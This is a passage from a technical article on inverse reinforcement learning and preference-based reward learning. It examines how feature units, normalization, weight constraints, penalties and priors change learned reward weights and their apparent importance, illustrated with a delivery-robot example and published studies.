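Min-max scaling to 0–10 turns the $200 difference in price into a difference of the full 10 points. The Cavalier scores highest at 7.0, ahead of the Saturn at 4.1 and the Accord at 3.0 (Monat prints 0.3, apparently a slip). After a full adjustment for range, Monat's weight on price is 0.179, and the Accord scores highest at 8.2, ahead of the Saturn at 2.4 and the Cavalier at 1.8.

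A global scale would stop the delivery robot's weights from changing with every new log, but someone still has to choose the ends of the scale. In the pandemic reward described earlier, severity can subtract at most 0.1 per step. Critical illness can subtract up to 10 if its scale runs to the whole population, but only 0.05 if no more than 0.5% of people are ever critically ill at once. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results are also discouraging for Monat's proposal, because weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues at least gives an explicit range for each feature, which readers can inspect and dispute.

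Exchange rates have problems too, since the rates people state can change with the options they are shown. Baron asked 53 people how much they would pay to buy a product from a store 30 minutes away instead of one 90 minutes away. The answers implied about $16 per hour saved for a $90 CD player and $29 for a $270 television. The closer store saved an hour in both cases, so no single pair of weights on time and money fits both answers.

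### The dispute over standardized coefficients

To find which of several inputs has the most influence on an outcome, social scientists often fit a regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs, and then standardize its coefficients. They multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input and divide by the standard deviation of the outcome. Dividing a reward feature by its standard deviation has the same effect on its weight as the multiplication.

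King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, objects that standardizing adds no information. In his invented example, each apple a person eats per week reduces yearly visits to the doctor by 1.5, and each orange by 0.25. Apples prevent more visits per fruit, but if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar spent each week prevents 3 visits a year if it buys apples and 5 if it buys oranges. Both comparisons make sense because apples and oranges can both be counted in pieces or in dollars. A third input, the person's opinion of doctors on a 10-point scale, shares no unit with apples, and King argues that dividing by standard deviations does not create one.

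He also shows how the result depends on the sample. For the three data points (2, 5), (4, 5) and (4, 6), written as (input, output), the slope is 0.25 and the standardized coefficient is 0.50. Adding the point (20, 9.5), which lies exactly on the fitted line, leaves the slope at 0.25 but nearly doubles the standardized coefficient to 0.98. The delivery robot's trip down the steps had the same effect on the weight for jolts.

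In *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) opposed using these coefficients as measures of effect in epidemiology. Baguley, writing about psychology, adds that researchers calculate the standard deviation from a sample but usually interpret the result as if it described the population. The corresponding mistake with a robot would be to normalize travel times by their spread on a test course and then read the weights as if they applied to a city.

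Gelman (2007) defends a version of the practice in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*. He points out that raw coefficients are often unreadable. In one survey, the coefficient of height in predicting the logarithm of men's earnings was 0.024 per inch, or 1,549 per mile. Choosing sensible units for every input takes thought, and researchers tend to report whatever units are in the data file. Gelman wants a better automatic default, reported alongside the original coefficients.

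He divides by two standard deviations to make numeric inputs comparable with yes-or-no ones. A yes-or-no input that is equally often 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so two standard deviations cover the whole step from no to yes. Suppose the delivery robot's reward also subtracted 0.8 for crossing a busy road. If time is divided by one standard deviation, its weight is −0.85, which looks about equal to the crossing penalty. Dividing by two makes the weight −1.70, the effect of going from a fairly quick trip to a fairly slow one, which is closer in kind to the step from not crossing to crossing.

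In Gelman's main example, a regression predicts which US party 989 people identify with. The coefficient for being Black is −0.98, and the coefficient for parents' party is 0.49 per point on its scale. Scaling the inputs leaves the coefficient for being Black unchanged but raises the one for parents' party to 1.66, making it the larger of the two in magnitude. Gelman considers the scaled version easier to read because it compares low and high values of each input.

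King and Gelman disagree less than their titles suggest, and their remaining dispute is whether scaling should be automatic. Gelman concedes that scaling does not make coefficients comparable across datasets or show causation. King allows that standard deviations may be the natural unit for some attitude scales and test scores, as long as researchers justify the choice for each variable. Baron makes a similar exception for exam marks, since the value of 10 extra points can depend on how widely the marks are spread. In *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference* (1991), King accepted that a critic, Robert Luskin, had shown how to get some useful information from standardized coefficients. The delivery robot's features all have familiar units, so King's case for leaving them unscaled is strong. Gelman's default is more useful for a feature such as Wu and colleagues'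 average squared jerk, whose raw unit means little to most readers.

Gelman also acknowledges an objection from the statistician Johan Bring, which applies to division by the maximum and min-max scaling as well. A weight describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, but the range or standard deviation comes from data in which the features vary together. In the robot's log, the 5 kJ range in energy is the difference between the fastest route and the slowest. Between routes whose times are within 30 seconds of each other, energy differs by at most 2 kJ, which is worth 0.2 in reward, compared with 0.5 for the full range.

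## What do unit-norm and simplex constraints do to apparent importance?

Feature normalization multiplies each weight by a different factor. Many methods also rescale the whole weight vector by one common factor, so that its length is 1 or its entries sum to 1. This leaves the exchange rates unchanged, but the weights now look like scores or percentages, and each one depends on all the others.

### Why methods fix the length

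Doubling the delivery robot's weights to −0.04, −0.2 and −1 doubles the rewards of trips A, B and C to −18, −17 and −19. B still ranks first and C last. Any positive multiple of a reward gives the same ranking and the same optimal behaviour, so the choices of someone who never errs contain no information about the length of the weight vector. All-zero weights are also a problem because they fit any behaviour.

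Self, Coleman and colleagues (2020) ran into both problems in *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses observations of a controller steering a system to estimate the cost that the controller is minimizing, which is a weighted sum of squares and products of the system's state and the control inputs. It looks for weights that make the error in the optimal-control equations zero. The true weights do this, but so does any positive multiple of them, and so do weights that are all zero.

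When β is fixed in the Boltzmann model, the length of the weight vector is not arbitrary. A longer vector makes the modelled person more consistent, so noisy answers contain information about the length. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not constrain their final weights when fitting them to noisy answers. A method that fixes both β and the length cannot adjust the length to compensate for a wrong β.

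### The conventions in use

Abbeel and Ng limit the Euclidean length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) to 1. The margin they maximize grows in proportion to this length, so whenever the margin is positive, the best vector has a length of exactly 1. They make a stricter assumption about the expert's true weights, whose absolute values must sum to at most 1. With features between 0 and 1, this keeps the reward at each step between −1 and 1.

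Biyik and colleagues also limit the Euclidean length to 1, but in their starting distribution over weights. They build on *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* by Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), who chose each question to rule out as much of the space of possible weights as they could.

Shi and Knox define the weight vector as a point on the unit sphere, so its length is fixed at 1, which leaves n − 1 numbers to learn for n features. Their implementation instead starts with the region where every weight is between 0 and 1, narrows it with each answer, and normalizes the result as needed.

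A simplex constraint requires weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) and *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) both use one. Qu and colleagues add it to rule out multiples of the same weights and the all-zero solution. It also keeps the reward bounded, which their error bounds require.

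For noiseless answers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues limit each weight to between −1 and 1. They require the preferred trajectory to outscore the other by at least 0.0001, which rules out setting every weight to zero. They then divide each weight by the sum of all the weights' absolute values.

Self and colleagues instead treat the weight on one control input as known. Its term in the equations is then a fixed number that the other terms must balance, which rules out both all-zero weights and multiples of the true weights. The taxi study described earlier set its scale similarly, by fixing the cost of interstate driving.

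The table shows the robot's weights under each of these rules and after division by the largest weight, which the roundabout study appears to have used. Each cell lists the weights for time, energy and jolts, in that order.

| Rule | Time in seconds | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | −0.02, −0.1, −0.5 | −1.2, −0.1, −0.5 |
| Euclidean length 1 | −0.04, −0.20, −0.98 | −0.92, −0.08, −0.38 |
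| Absolute values sum to 1 | −0.03, −0.16, −0.81 | −0.67, −0.06, −0.28 |
| Largest weight has size 1 | −0.04, −0.20, −1 | −1, −0.08, −0.42 |
| Energy weight fixed at −1 | −0.2, −1, −5 | −12, −1, −5 |

All ten cells describe the same preference, in which one jolt is as bad as 25 seconds or 5 kJ. The rules here only rewrite a known direction. A constraint applied during learning can also affect which direction the method finds, and that effect depends on the units.

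Rescaling also doesn't settle the direction of the weight vector when the data leave it open. As noted earlier, the weights −0.02, −0.1 and −0.5 fit a person who always picks trip B, and so do −0.02, −1 and 0. After division by the sum of absolute values, jolts account for 81% of the total in the first case and 0% in the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that their noiseless method may not have a unique solution, so its percentages can depend on which solution the software returns.

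### What the percentages measure

Changing the unit of time from seconds to minutes reduces jolts' share of the total weight from 81% to 28%. Under the Euclidean rule, the size of their weight falls from 0.98 to 0.38. Nothing about jolts has changed, including their unit. Before rescaling, changing the unit of time affected only the weight on time, but after rescaling it affects all three weights.

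The 81% means that if a trip gets one second longer, uses one more kilojoule and has one more jolt, the jolt accounts for 81% of the lost reward. If time is measured in minutes, the jolt accounts for 28% of the reward lost to one more minute, one more kilojoule and one more jolt. Few readers who see "jolts: 81%" will think of it as a comparison between one second, one kilojoule and one jolt.

Dividing the pandemic reward's published weights by their sum gives critical illness 98.8%, severity 1.0% and stage changes 0.2%. Expressing the same reward in the alternative units given earlier changes these shares to 24%, 29% and 47%.

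Swing weights also sum to 1, but they would not change if time were measured in minutes, because each weight refers to a stated range rather than a single unit.

Euclidean weights are not shares, because their squares sum to 1 but their sizes generally do not. The sizes of the robot's three weights in seconds add up to 1.22. The typical size of a Euclidean weight also depends on the number of features. If all features have equal weights, each weight is 0.5 with 4 features and 0.1 with 100, whereas the shares would be 25% and 1%.

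Fixing one weight avoids some of these problems. With energy at −1, the weight on jolts is −5 in both columns of the table, because one jolt is as bad as 5 kJ whatever the unit of time. Changing that unit changes only the weight on time. But the designer must know the sign of the reference weight and be confident that it is not close to zero. If the person barely cared about energy, and its original weight were −0.001, fixing it at −1 would make the other two −20 and −500. Self and colleagues can rely on their reference weight because the type of control problem they study requires a positive penalty on control effort.

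### What a simplex assumes about signs

Simplex weights cannot be negative, so increasing a feature can never lower the reward. The robot's designers would have to replace travel time, energy and jolts with their negatives, or with the amounts saved. The weights would then be 0.03, 0.16 and 0.81.

If they forgot, the method could still find weights that fit. With the original features and weights of 0.015 on time, 0.005 on energy and 0.98 on jolts, trips A, B and C have rewards of 6.56, 6.79 and 6.14. Trip B is the best, as observed, but the weights describe someone who likes jolts, delays and wasted energy.

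Shi and Knox's starting region also assumes that no weight is negative, and they recommend a box from −1 to 1 if some weights may be negative. Their example features include trip duration and trip cost, whose signs a designer would need to flip before using the non-negative version.

Syed and Schapire fix the sign of each feature in advance, so that a higher value counts as better. In their driving simulator, one feature is 0 during a collision and 0.5 otherwise, another is 0 on the grass and 0.5 otherwise, and a third rises with speed. They give the learner a deliberately bad expert who drives slowly, aims for other cars and leaves the road.

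| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | medium | 0 | 0 |

The sign assumption lets the learner outperform its teacher, which is useful if the goal is good driving. But it is a drawback for describing the teacher, because no point on the simplex represents someone who wants to crash.

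In Syed and Schapire's method, the learner chooses how to drive, and an opponent chooses the weights to make the learner look as bad as possible next to the expert. Weights that are non-negative and sum to 1 can serve as the opponent's probabilities, which makes this a standard two-player game. After each round, weight shifts towards the features on which the learner compares worst with the expert. A large weight therefore marks a weakness of the learner. It is not an estimate of what the expert wants and may have little to do with the expert's priorities.

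When the sign of a feature is uncertain, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. To allow for every reward that Abbeel and Ng's assumption permits, they also add a feature that is always zero, which can absorb unused weight. With these extra features, different shares can produce the same reward. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a feature and 0.2 on its negative gives the same reward as 0.3 on the feature, 0 on its negative and an extra 0.4 on the zero feature. A reader who looked only at the original feature would see a share of 50% in the first case and 30% in the second.

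### Adding or splitting a feature

Suppose the designers add the penalty of 0.8 for crossing a busy road, and the other three weights stay as they were.

| Feature | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 3% | 1% |
| Energy (kilojoules) | 16% | 7% |
| Jolts | 81% | 35% |
| Busy road crossings | – | 56% |

When a new feature gets a non-zero weight, every other share has to fall because the total is fixed. Here, the share for jolts falls by more than half and the Euclidean weight on jolts falls from 0.98 to 0.53, though the person would still accept 25 extra seconds to avoid a jolt.

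Splitting a feature, by contrast, raises its combined share. If the designers count jolts on pavements and roads separately, each type gets a weight of −0.5, because each jolt is as bad as before. The two types together have 89% of the total, up from 81%. A designer could make almost any concern look dominant by dividing it into enough categories.

### A published example: driving styles

Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of driving in each of five styles and published some of the learned weights. In the "nice" style, avoiding collisions was the highest priority. In the "middle lane" style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The nice driver's weight on collisions is −0.077, while the middle-lane driver's weight on the middle lane is 0.813. A reader could easily conclude that the nice driver cared only a tenth as much about collisions as the middle-lane driver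 cared about the lane.

Another explanation is that the table leaves out nine of the method's 15 features. The six printed are collisions and the five positions across the road, including the verge on each side. The other nine indicate how far away the nearest car in the lane is. For the middle-lane driver, the six printed weights have a Euclidean length of 0.999, which suggests that Abbeel and Ng report vectors of length 1. For the nice driver, the six have a length of only 0.095. If the full vector also has length 1, the nine distance features would account for 99% of the sum of squares. The concern about other cars would then be spread over many features, with only a small part of it in the one labelled "collision".

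Fixing the weight vector's length leaves another ambiguity in the lane weights. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so adding the same number to all five weights adds a constant to the reward at every step. This doesn't change behaviour in a drive with a fixed number of steps. The table adds 0.51 to each of the middle-lane driver's weights, just enough to make them all non-negative, as a simplex requires. Each percentage is a weight's absolute value as a share of the sum of all five absolute values.

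| Position | Published weight | Share | Shifted weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road left | −0.011 | 1% | 0.499 | 20% |
| Left lane | −0.277 | 17% | 0.233 | 9% |
| Middle lane | 0.813 | 50% | 1.323 | 52% |
| Right lane | −0.510 | 31% | 0 | 0% |
| Off-road right | −0.015 | 1% | 0.495 | 19% |

The right lane's share falls from second-largest to zero, and both verges rise from almost nothing to about a fifth. Even the signs depend on the convention. The five published weights sum to zero in all five driving styles, apart from rounding. This version has the smallest Euclidean length, so a limit on length favours it. A positive weight therefore means a position is better than the average of the five, and a weight near zero does not mean that the driver was indifferent to it. Only the differences between the lane weights affect behaviour, and they are the same in both versions.

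### Averages over uncertain weights

Methods that keep a probability distribution over weights often summarize it by its mean. When every candidate vector has length 1, a feature's mean weight depends on both how much the feature matters and how uncertain its weight is.

Suppose a reward has two features, minutes saved and minutes spent in a park, and the person's answers so far don't show whether they want the robot to go through the park. The weight vector lies on the unit circle, so it is (cos θ, sin θ) for some angle θ. Suppose that, given those answers, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −60° and 60°.

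The weight on minutes saved is then between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.83. The weight on the park is between −0.87 and 0.87, with a mean of 0 because the positive and negative values cancel. Its absolute value averages 0.48 and has a 25% chance of exceeding the weight on minutes saved. Someone who saw only the mean of (0.83, 0) would conclude that the park is irrelevant.

Now suppose the person says that they like the park, which limits θ to between 0° and 60°. The mean becomes (0.83, 0.48). The mean weight on the park has risen from 0 to 0.48 only because the sign of the weight is now known. The weight's average absolute size has not changed.

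The mean vector, (0.83, 0), has a length of 0.83, and the shortfall from 1 is a sign of uncertainty. Rescaling it to length 1 gives (1, 0), the same result as for a person who is known not to care about the park. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, avoid this rescaling when they measure how much a learner knows. They average the agreement between each candidate vector and the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement. They point out that a single well-chosen answer can make the rescaled mean exactly right while the learner is still very unsure. With 10 features, the fewest in their simulations, the rescaled mean after one such answer would have an agreement of 1 with the true vector, but the average agreement would be only about 0.26. With 30 features, the most in their simulations, the average would be about 0.15.

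The starting distribution also affects the mean, especially after only a few answers. Before the person has answered any questions, the mean depends only on this distribution, not on what the person values. If all directions are equally likely, every weight has a mean of 0, as if nothing mattered. With three features on a simplex and all points equally likely, each mean is 1/3, as if everything mattered equally.

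Reporting a range for each weight distinguishes the person who is known not to care about the park from the person whose view is unknown. Both have a weight of 0, but the first has almost no spread, while the second has a range from −0.87 to 0.87.

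## Can feature scaling change the preferences that are learned?

Rescaling a finished reward changes its weights but not its ranking of trips. However, designers choose units and normalization before they fit the weights. Suppose they fit the delivery robot's weights twice from the same answers, once with time in seconds and once in minutes. With some methods, the only difference is that the weight on time is 60 times larger in minutes. With others, the trade-off between jolts and time also changes, so the two fitted rewards can favour different trips.

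### Maximum likelihood converts exactly

Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable, with no other condition. Let L(w) be the probability of all the answers under weights w, and let L′(w′) be their probability under weights w′ after the units are changed so that Φᵢ′ = cᵢΦᵢ, where every cᵢ is positive.

1. Convert any weight vector w by setting wᵢ′ = wᵢ/cᵢ. Every trajectory keeps its reward, so every answer keeps its probability, and L′(w′) = L(w).
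2. Let ŵ be the best weights in the old units and ŵ′ their conversion. Suppose some other vector v′ did better in the new units, so that L′(v′) > L′(ŵ′).
3. Convert v′ back by setting vᵢ = cᵢvᵢ′. Then L(v) = L′(v′) > L′(ŵ′) = L(ŵ), which contradicts the assumption that ŵ was best.

So ŵ′ is the best fit in the new units, and a jolt is still worth the same number of seconds. The argument also applies to demonstrations and to any reversible mixing of the features.

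The proof requires that the probability depend on the weights only through the rewards, that the method consider every weight vector, and that it reach the maximum. A penalty or prior on the weights breaks the first condition because it adds a term that depends on the weights themselves. Limiting the length of the weight vector breaks the second, and stopping gradient descent early breaks the third. The proof still holds if weights must be non-negative, since changing a unit never changes a weight's sign.

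For noisy answers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fit their final weights with no penalty, so in that step, changing a feature's units rescales its weight without changing the learned preferences. Units could still affect which questions they ask, and therefore what data they collect, because they choose questions using an ensemble of ten small neural networks, which they train with a penalty on the weights and only ten gradient steps after each answer.

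The likelihood must also have a maximum. If some weights agree with every answer, scaling them up always raises the probability of those answers, so the result depends on where the software stops.

### Penalties on large weights

Many methods subtract a penalty from the measure of fit to keep weights from growing large when there is little evidence for them. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. When time is measured in seconds, the robot's time weight of −0.02 adds 0.0004 to the sum of squares. When it is measured in minutes, the same preference has a weight of −1.2 and adds 1.44, which is 3,600 times as much. The penalty is therefore largest for features recorded in large units, because their weights are numerically large.

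Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, give formulas for the case where people supply numerical ratings and the features are uncorrelated. Without noise, a feature with variance v in n observations gets these weights:

- An L2 penalty of strength λ multiplies the true weight by nv/(nv + λ).
- An L1 penalty of strength λ moves the true weight towards zero by λ/(nv), stopping at zero.

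Time and jolts are uncorrelated in the robot's log of 100 trips. Suppose a person who cares only about these two features rates every trip, and the ratings exactly follow weights of −0.02 for time and −0.5 for jolts. The variance of jolts is 0.8. The variance of time is 1,800 in seconds, 0.5 in minutes and 0.00014 in hours. The table shows how much time is equivalent to one jolt under the fitted weights, with λ = 100 for L2 and λ = 20 for L1.

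| Unit of time | No penalty | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 25 s | 11 s | 13 s |
| Minutes | 25 s | 33 s | 19 s |
| Hours | 25 s | 22 hours | no finite rate (time weight is 0) |

The ratings contain no errors, so the penalty alone causes the differences from 25 seconds. These penalties are strong for so few trips. With 10,000 trips and the same L2 penalty, the rate would be 24.7 seconds if time is measured in seconds and 25.2 seconds if it is measured in minutes.

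Limiting the length of the weight vector has a similar effect. With time in seconds, the two true weights have a Euclidean length of 0.50, so a limit of 1 doesn't affect the fit. With time in minutes, their length is 1.3, so the limit excludes them. The best fit of length 1 is −0.91 per minute and −0.42 per jolt, which makes one jolt equivalent to 27.5 seconds.

Normalizing the features removes the dependence on units, but the result then depends on which normalization is used. With the same 100 trips and L2 penalty, dividing by the standard deviation gives 25 seconds per jolt, min-max scaling gives 37.5, and dividing by the maximum gives 118. The first figure is correct because dividing by the standard deviation gives every feature the same variance, so the penalty shrinks both weights by the same factor. When features are correlated, the penalty can shrink the weights by different factors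 even after this normalization.

Larsson and Wallin found that the choice of normalization can also greatly change the coefficients on real data. They fitted regressions with an L1 penalty to four datasets, normalizing by either the standard deviation or the largest absolute value, and converted the coefficients back to the original units. In the triazines dataset, the five largest coefficients under the first normalization were all zero under the second. In a housing dataset, one coefficient went from −1.4 to −0.78 and another from 0.27 to zero. These differences remained even though they chose the strength of the penalty in the usual way, by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data held back from the fit.

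The variance of a yes-or-no feature depends on how common a "yes" is. Suppose half the trips in one log cross a busy road, but only a tenth do in another. With 100 trips and λ = 100, an L2 penalty shrinks the weight on crossing to 20% of its true value in the first log and 8% in the second, although the person minds crossing equally in both. Dividing the feature by its standard deviation fixes this for L2 penalties, and dividing by its variance fixes it for L1. Larsson and Wallin show that no scaling of this kind works when a method uses both penalties, and that either correction makes the estimates noisier.

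The roundabout study described earlier both divided features by their maximum and penalized the weights. The normalization may therefore have affected the learned preference as well as how the table presents it.

### Fixed priors

A Bayesian method starts with a distribution over weights, called a prior. If the prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its logarithm is −Σwᵢ²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so finding the most probable weights is the same as fitting with an L2 penalty. A standard deviation of 1 per second corresponds to 60 per minute, so keeping σ at 1 when the unit changes from seconds to minutes changes the assumption about the person.

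A prior on directions has the same problem, even though it looks neutral. Mirenzi and Admoni, for example, represent the learner's belief with weight vectors of length 1. With only time and jolts as features, these vectors are points (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle. If all angles are equally likely, the weight on jolts has a one-half probability of being larger in absolute value than the weight on time, so one unit of either feature is equally likely to outweigh one unit of the other.

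The ratio of the weights' sizes is |tan θ|, which has a median of 1. The median exchange rate is therefore one second per jolt if time is measured in seconds, and one minute per jolt if it is measured in minutes. The chance that a jolt is worth at least 25 seconds is 2.5% using seconds and 75% using minutes.

The prior matters less as the person answers more questions. Suppose they make no errors and want both to save time and to avoid jolts. They accept an extra jolt to save 60 seconds but refuse one to save 10, so avoiding a jolt is worth between 10 and 60 seconds to them. Two more answers narrow the range to between 20 and 30 seconds.

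| Known rate per jolt | Median, time in seconds | Median, time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 s | 60 s |
| Between 10 and 60 s | 17 s | 31 s |
| Between 20 and 30 s | 24.0 s | 24.9 s |

Designers can avoid the problem by converting the prior along with the features. They can also state the prior as a belief about exchange rates between features, for example that a jolt is probably worth between 5 seconds and 2 minutes.

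### Margins and noiseless comparisons

Margin methods choose the weight vector of limited length that gives the preferred option the largest lead in reward. With only one comparison, that vector points in the direction of the feature difference between the two options. If the chosen trip is 60 seconds faster and has two fewer jolts, the weights on time and jolts are in the ratio 60 to 2, so a jolt is worth a thirtieth of a second. If time is measured in minutes instead, the ratio is 1 to 2, and a jolt is worth 120 seconds.

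These answers differ by a factor of 3,600 because the unit affects both the time values and the weight learned from them. Recording time in minutes instead of seconds makes the difference in time 60 times smaller, which makes its weight 60 times smaller too. Keeping the same preference would require a weight 60 times larger. Abbeel and Ng's method sets its first weights this way, in proportion to the expert's average feature totals minus those of an arbitrary first policy.

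Further comparisons can remove the dependence on units. For the person who accepts a jolt to save 60 seconds but not to save 10, the two margins are 60a − b and b − 10a, where a is the penalty per second and b is the penalty per jolt. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, which gives b = 35a. Working in minutes also gives 35 seconds per jolt. When there are fewer informative comparisons than features, the limit on length determines whatever the answers leave open, and its effect depends on the units.

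Units can also affect which comparisons a person sees. For noiseless answers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues look for the pair of trips whose difference in reward has the widest range across the remaining weight vectors. Before any answers, when each weight can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the width of this range is twice the sum of the absolute feature differences.

| Difference between the trips | Gap with time in seconds | Gap with time in minutes |
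|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds and 1 jolt | 122 | 4 |
| 6 seconds and 3 jolts | 18 | 6.2 |

The method would ask about the first pair if time is in seconds and the second if it is in minutes.

Shi and Knox choose each question so that either answer rules out many of the weights that are still possible, and they stop once each weight is known to within a set tolerance. The unit affects how precise the result is. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, the larger weight is scaled to 1, and the true rate is 25 seconds per jolt. With time in seconds, the time weight is 0.04, and the tolerance allows any rate from 20 to 33 seconds per jolt. With time in minutes, the jolt weight is 0.42, and the range is only 24.4 to 25.6 seconds.

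### Gradient descent that stops early

Gradient descent improves the fit by repeatedly changing each weight in proportion to the slope of the fit with respect to that weight. If a change of unit multiplies a feature by c, it also multiplies the slope by c, and converting the step back to the old units multiplies it by c again. Changing the unit of time from seconds to minutes makes c equal to 1/60, so the time weight moves 3,600 times more slowly relative to its final value.

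Suppose a designer fits the weights to the 100 rated trips by gradient descent on half the average squared error, starting both weights at zero and using a step size of 0.001. After 100 steps, the fitted weights make a jolt worth 1.9 seconds if time is measured in seconds and 39 seconds if it is measured in minutes. After 10,000 steps, the two values are 25.0 and 25.2 seconds. The weights express the same preference in either unit once the fit converges, but if the designer stops after 100 steps, the learned preference depends heavily on the unit of time.

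### Neu and Szepesvári's test

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2007), Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári argue that a guarantee given by Abbeel and Ng depends on a hidden assumption about how the features are scaled. The guarantee is that matching the expert's feature totals to within ε also matches the reward to within ε.

Its counterexample has two features with equal true weights of √2/2. The expert's feature totals are 0 and some positive number φ. The learner's are −ε and φ. (The paper prints 0 for the learner's second total, but its formula requires φ.) Now multiply the features in the true reward by λ₁ and λ₂, while the learner goes on matching the original totals. The learner's reward as a fraction of the expert's is

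1 − (λ₁/λ₂) × ε/φ

When ε = 0.1 and φ = 10, the learner earns 99% of the expert's reward if the scales are equal (λ₁ = λ₂) and 40% if λ₁/λ₂ is 60. If λ₁/λ₂ is 3,600, the learner's reward is negative and 35 times the size of the expert's. No positive lower bound on the learner's share of the expert's reward holds for every scaling.

The guarantee technically still holds in this example, because it limits the absolute loss and assumes that the true weights are small. In the original features, the weights in the last case are in the ratio 3,600 to 1. Shrinking them to length 1 gives the expert a reward of about 0.003 and the learner about −0.097. The gap of 0.1 is exactly what the guarantee allows, but it is far larger than the expert's reward, so a tolerance that looks strict in one set of units can be useless in another.

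The paper's remedy is to fit the expert's choices directly and use natural gradients. A natural gradient method measures the length of a step by the change in the policy, whereas an ordinary one measures it by the change in the weights. For a single weight, multiplying the feature by c multiplies the gradient by c and the correction for policy change by c². Dividing the gradient by the correction scales the step by 1/c, the same factor by which the weight must change to keep the reward the same.

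The main test used a 10×10 grid in which a move in one of four directions succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five essentially random features, with random weights between −1 and 1. Unless the experiment varied the amount of data, the learner saw ten optimal trajectories of 100 steps each. The error was the squared difference between the learned and expert action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visited each state.

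The paper compared natural gradients, plain gradients and RPROP, a gradient method with adaptive step sizes, with Abbeel and Ng's margin method. It tested them on the original features, on features multiplied by a random matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and on features with added noise of up to half their maximum. The table gives mean errors, with deviations in brackets.

| Method | Original features | Transformed features | Noisy features |
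|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Plain gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Max margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

After the transformation, the margin method's error rose from 0.047 to 0.070, while the error of natural gradients fell from 0.005 to 0. The rise is weak evidence that the transformation hurt the margin method, because the standard deviation on the original features was 0.148. Even with 25 runs, the number used for the paper's learning curves on transformed features, the standard error of that mean would be about 0.03, more than the rise. The comparison also favoured the margin method, because the paper scored it on the best policy from its first 100 iterations.

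Plain gradients had a larger relative change, from 0.001 to 0.026. The learning curves show that the transformation slowed them but they eventually reached good solutions, as expected from the argument about early stopping.

The random matrix turns each feature into a mixture of all five, so a new feature might be 0.3 of the old first feature plus 0.8 of the second, and so on. Mixtures with only positive coefficients also tend to resemble each other, which slows learning with plain gradients. The experiment therefore shows sensitivity to a broader class of changes than changes of units, and does not isolate the effect of units. It also measured errors in behaviour, so it does not show how the ranking of the weights changed.

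A second test used a sailing problem whose true weights ranged from −1 to −100,000. Natural gradients again did better than the margin method, this time on the share of states where the learned action differed from the optimal one. This test did not vary the scale of the features.

### Later work

In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári (2008) sorted five methods by whether they depend on the scale of the features. They classed three as scale-dependent: Abbeel and Ng's projection method (a simpler version of the margin method), Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method, and max-margin planning. Their own 2007 method and the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues avoid the problem because they compare probability distributions over actions or trajectories instead of feature totals.

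The same paper suggests adding an L2 penalty to most of these methods to help with model selection. The penalty would bring back the dependence on units, even for the maximum entropy method. The paper's experiments, on finding the grammatical structure of sentences, could not show this effect because the features counted uses of grammar rules and had no competing units.

Arora and Doshi cite the 2007 paper as proof that the accuracy of inverse reinforcement learning is closely tied to feature scaling. This claim is too general, because unpenalized maximum likelihood is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and its weights convert exactly when features are rescaled.

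More recent work uses similar mathematics for other purposes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes natural gradients for training a policy when the reward is known, and notes that the direction of each step does not depend on how the designer parameterizes the policy. In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of matrix to reduce the computation needed for reward learning. Their matrix measures how the policy responds to its own parameters, not to the reward weights, so it does not by itself make the learned reward independent of feature units.

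Units can also affect which features are included in the reward. Qu and colleagues choose between candidate sets of features by adding a complexity penalty to each set's error. When the weights sum to 1, this penalty grows with the largest value of each feature, so it is largest for features recorded in small units, whereas an L2 penalty is largest for features recorded in large units. If each of the robot's logged trips is treated as a single step, and time and energy explain the demonstrations as well as energy and jolts do, the choice between the two sets depends on the unit of time. With time in seconds, the largest values add up to 345 for time and energy and 28 for energy and jolts, so the method would drop time. With time in hours, the sum for time and energy falls to 25.1, so the method would drop jolts.

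## Why is the rationality coefficient tied to the size of the weights?

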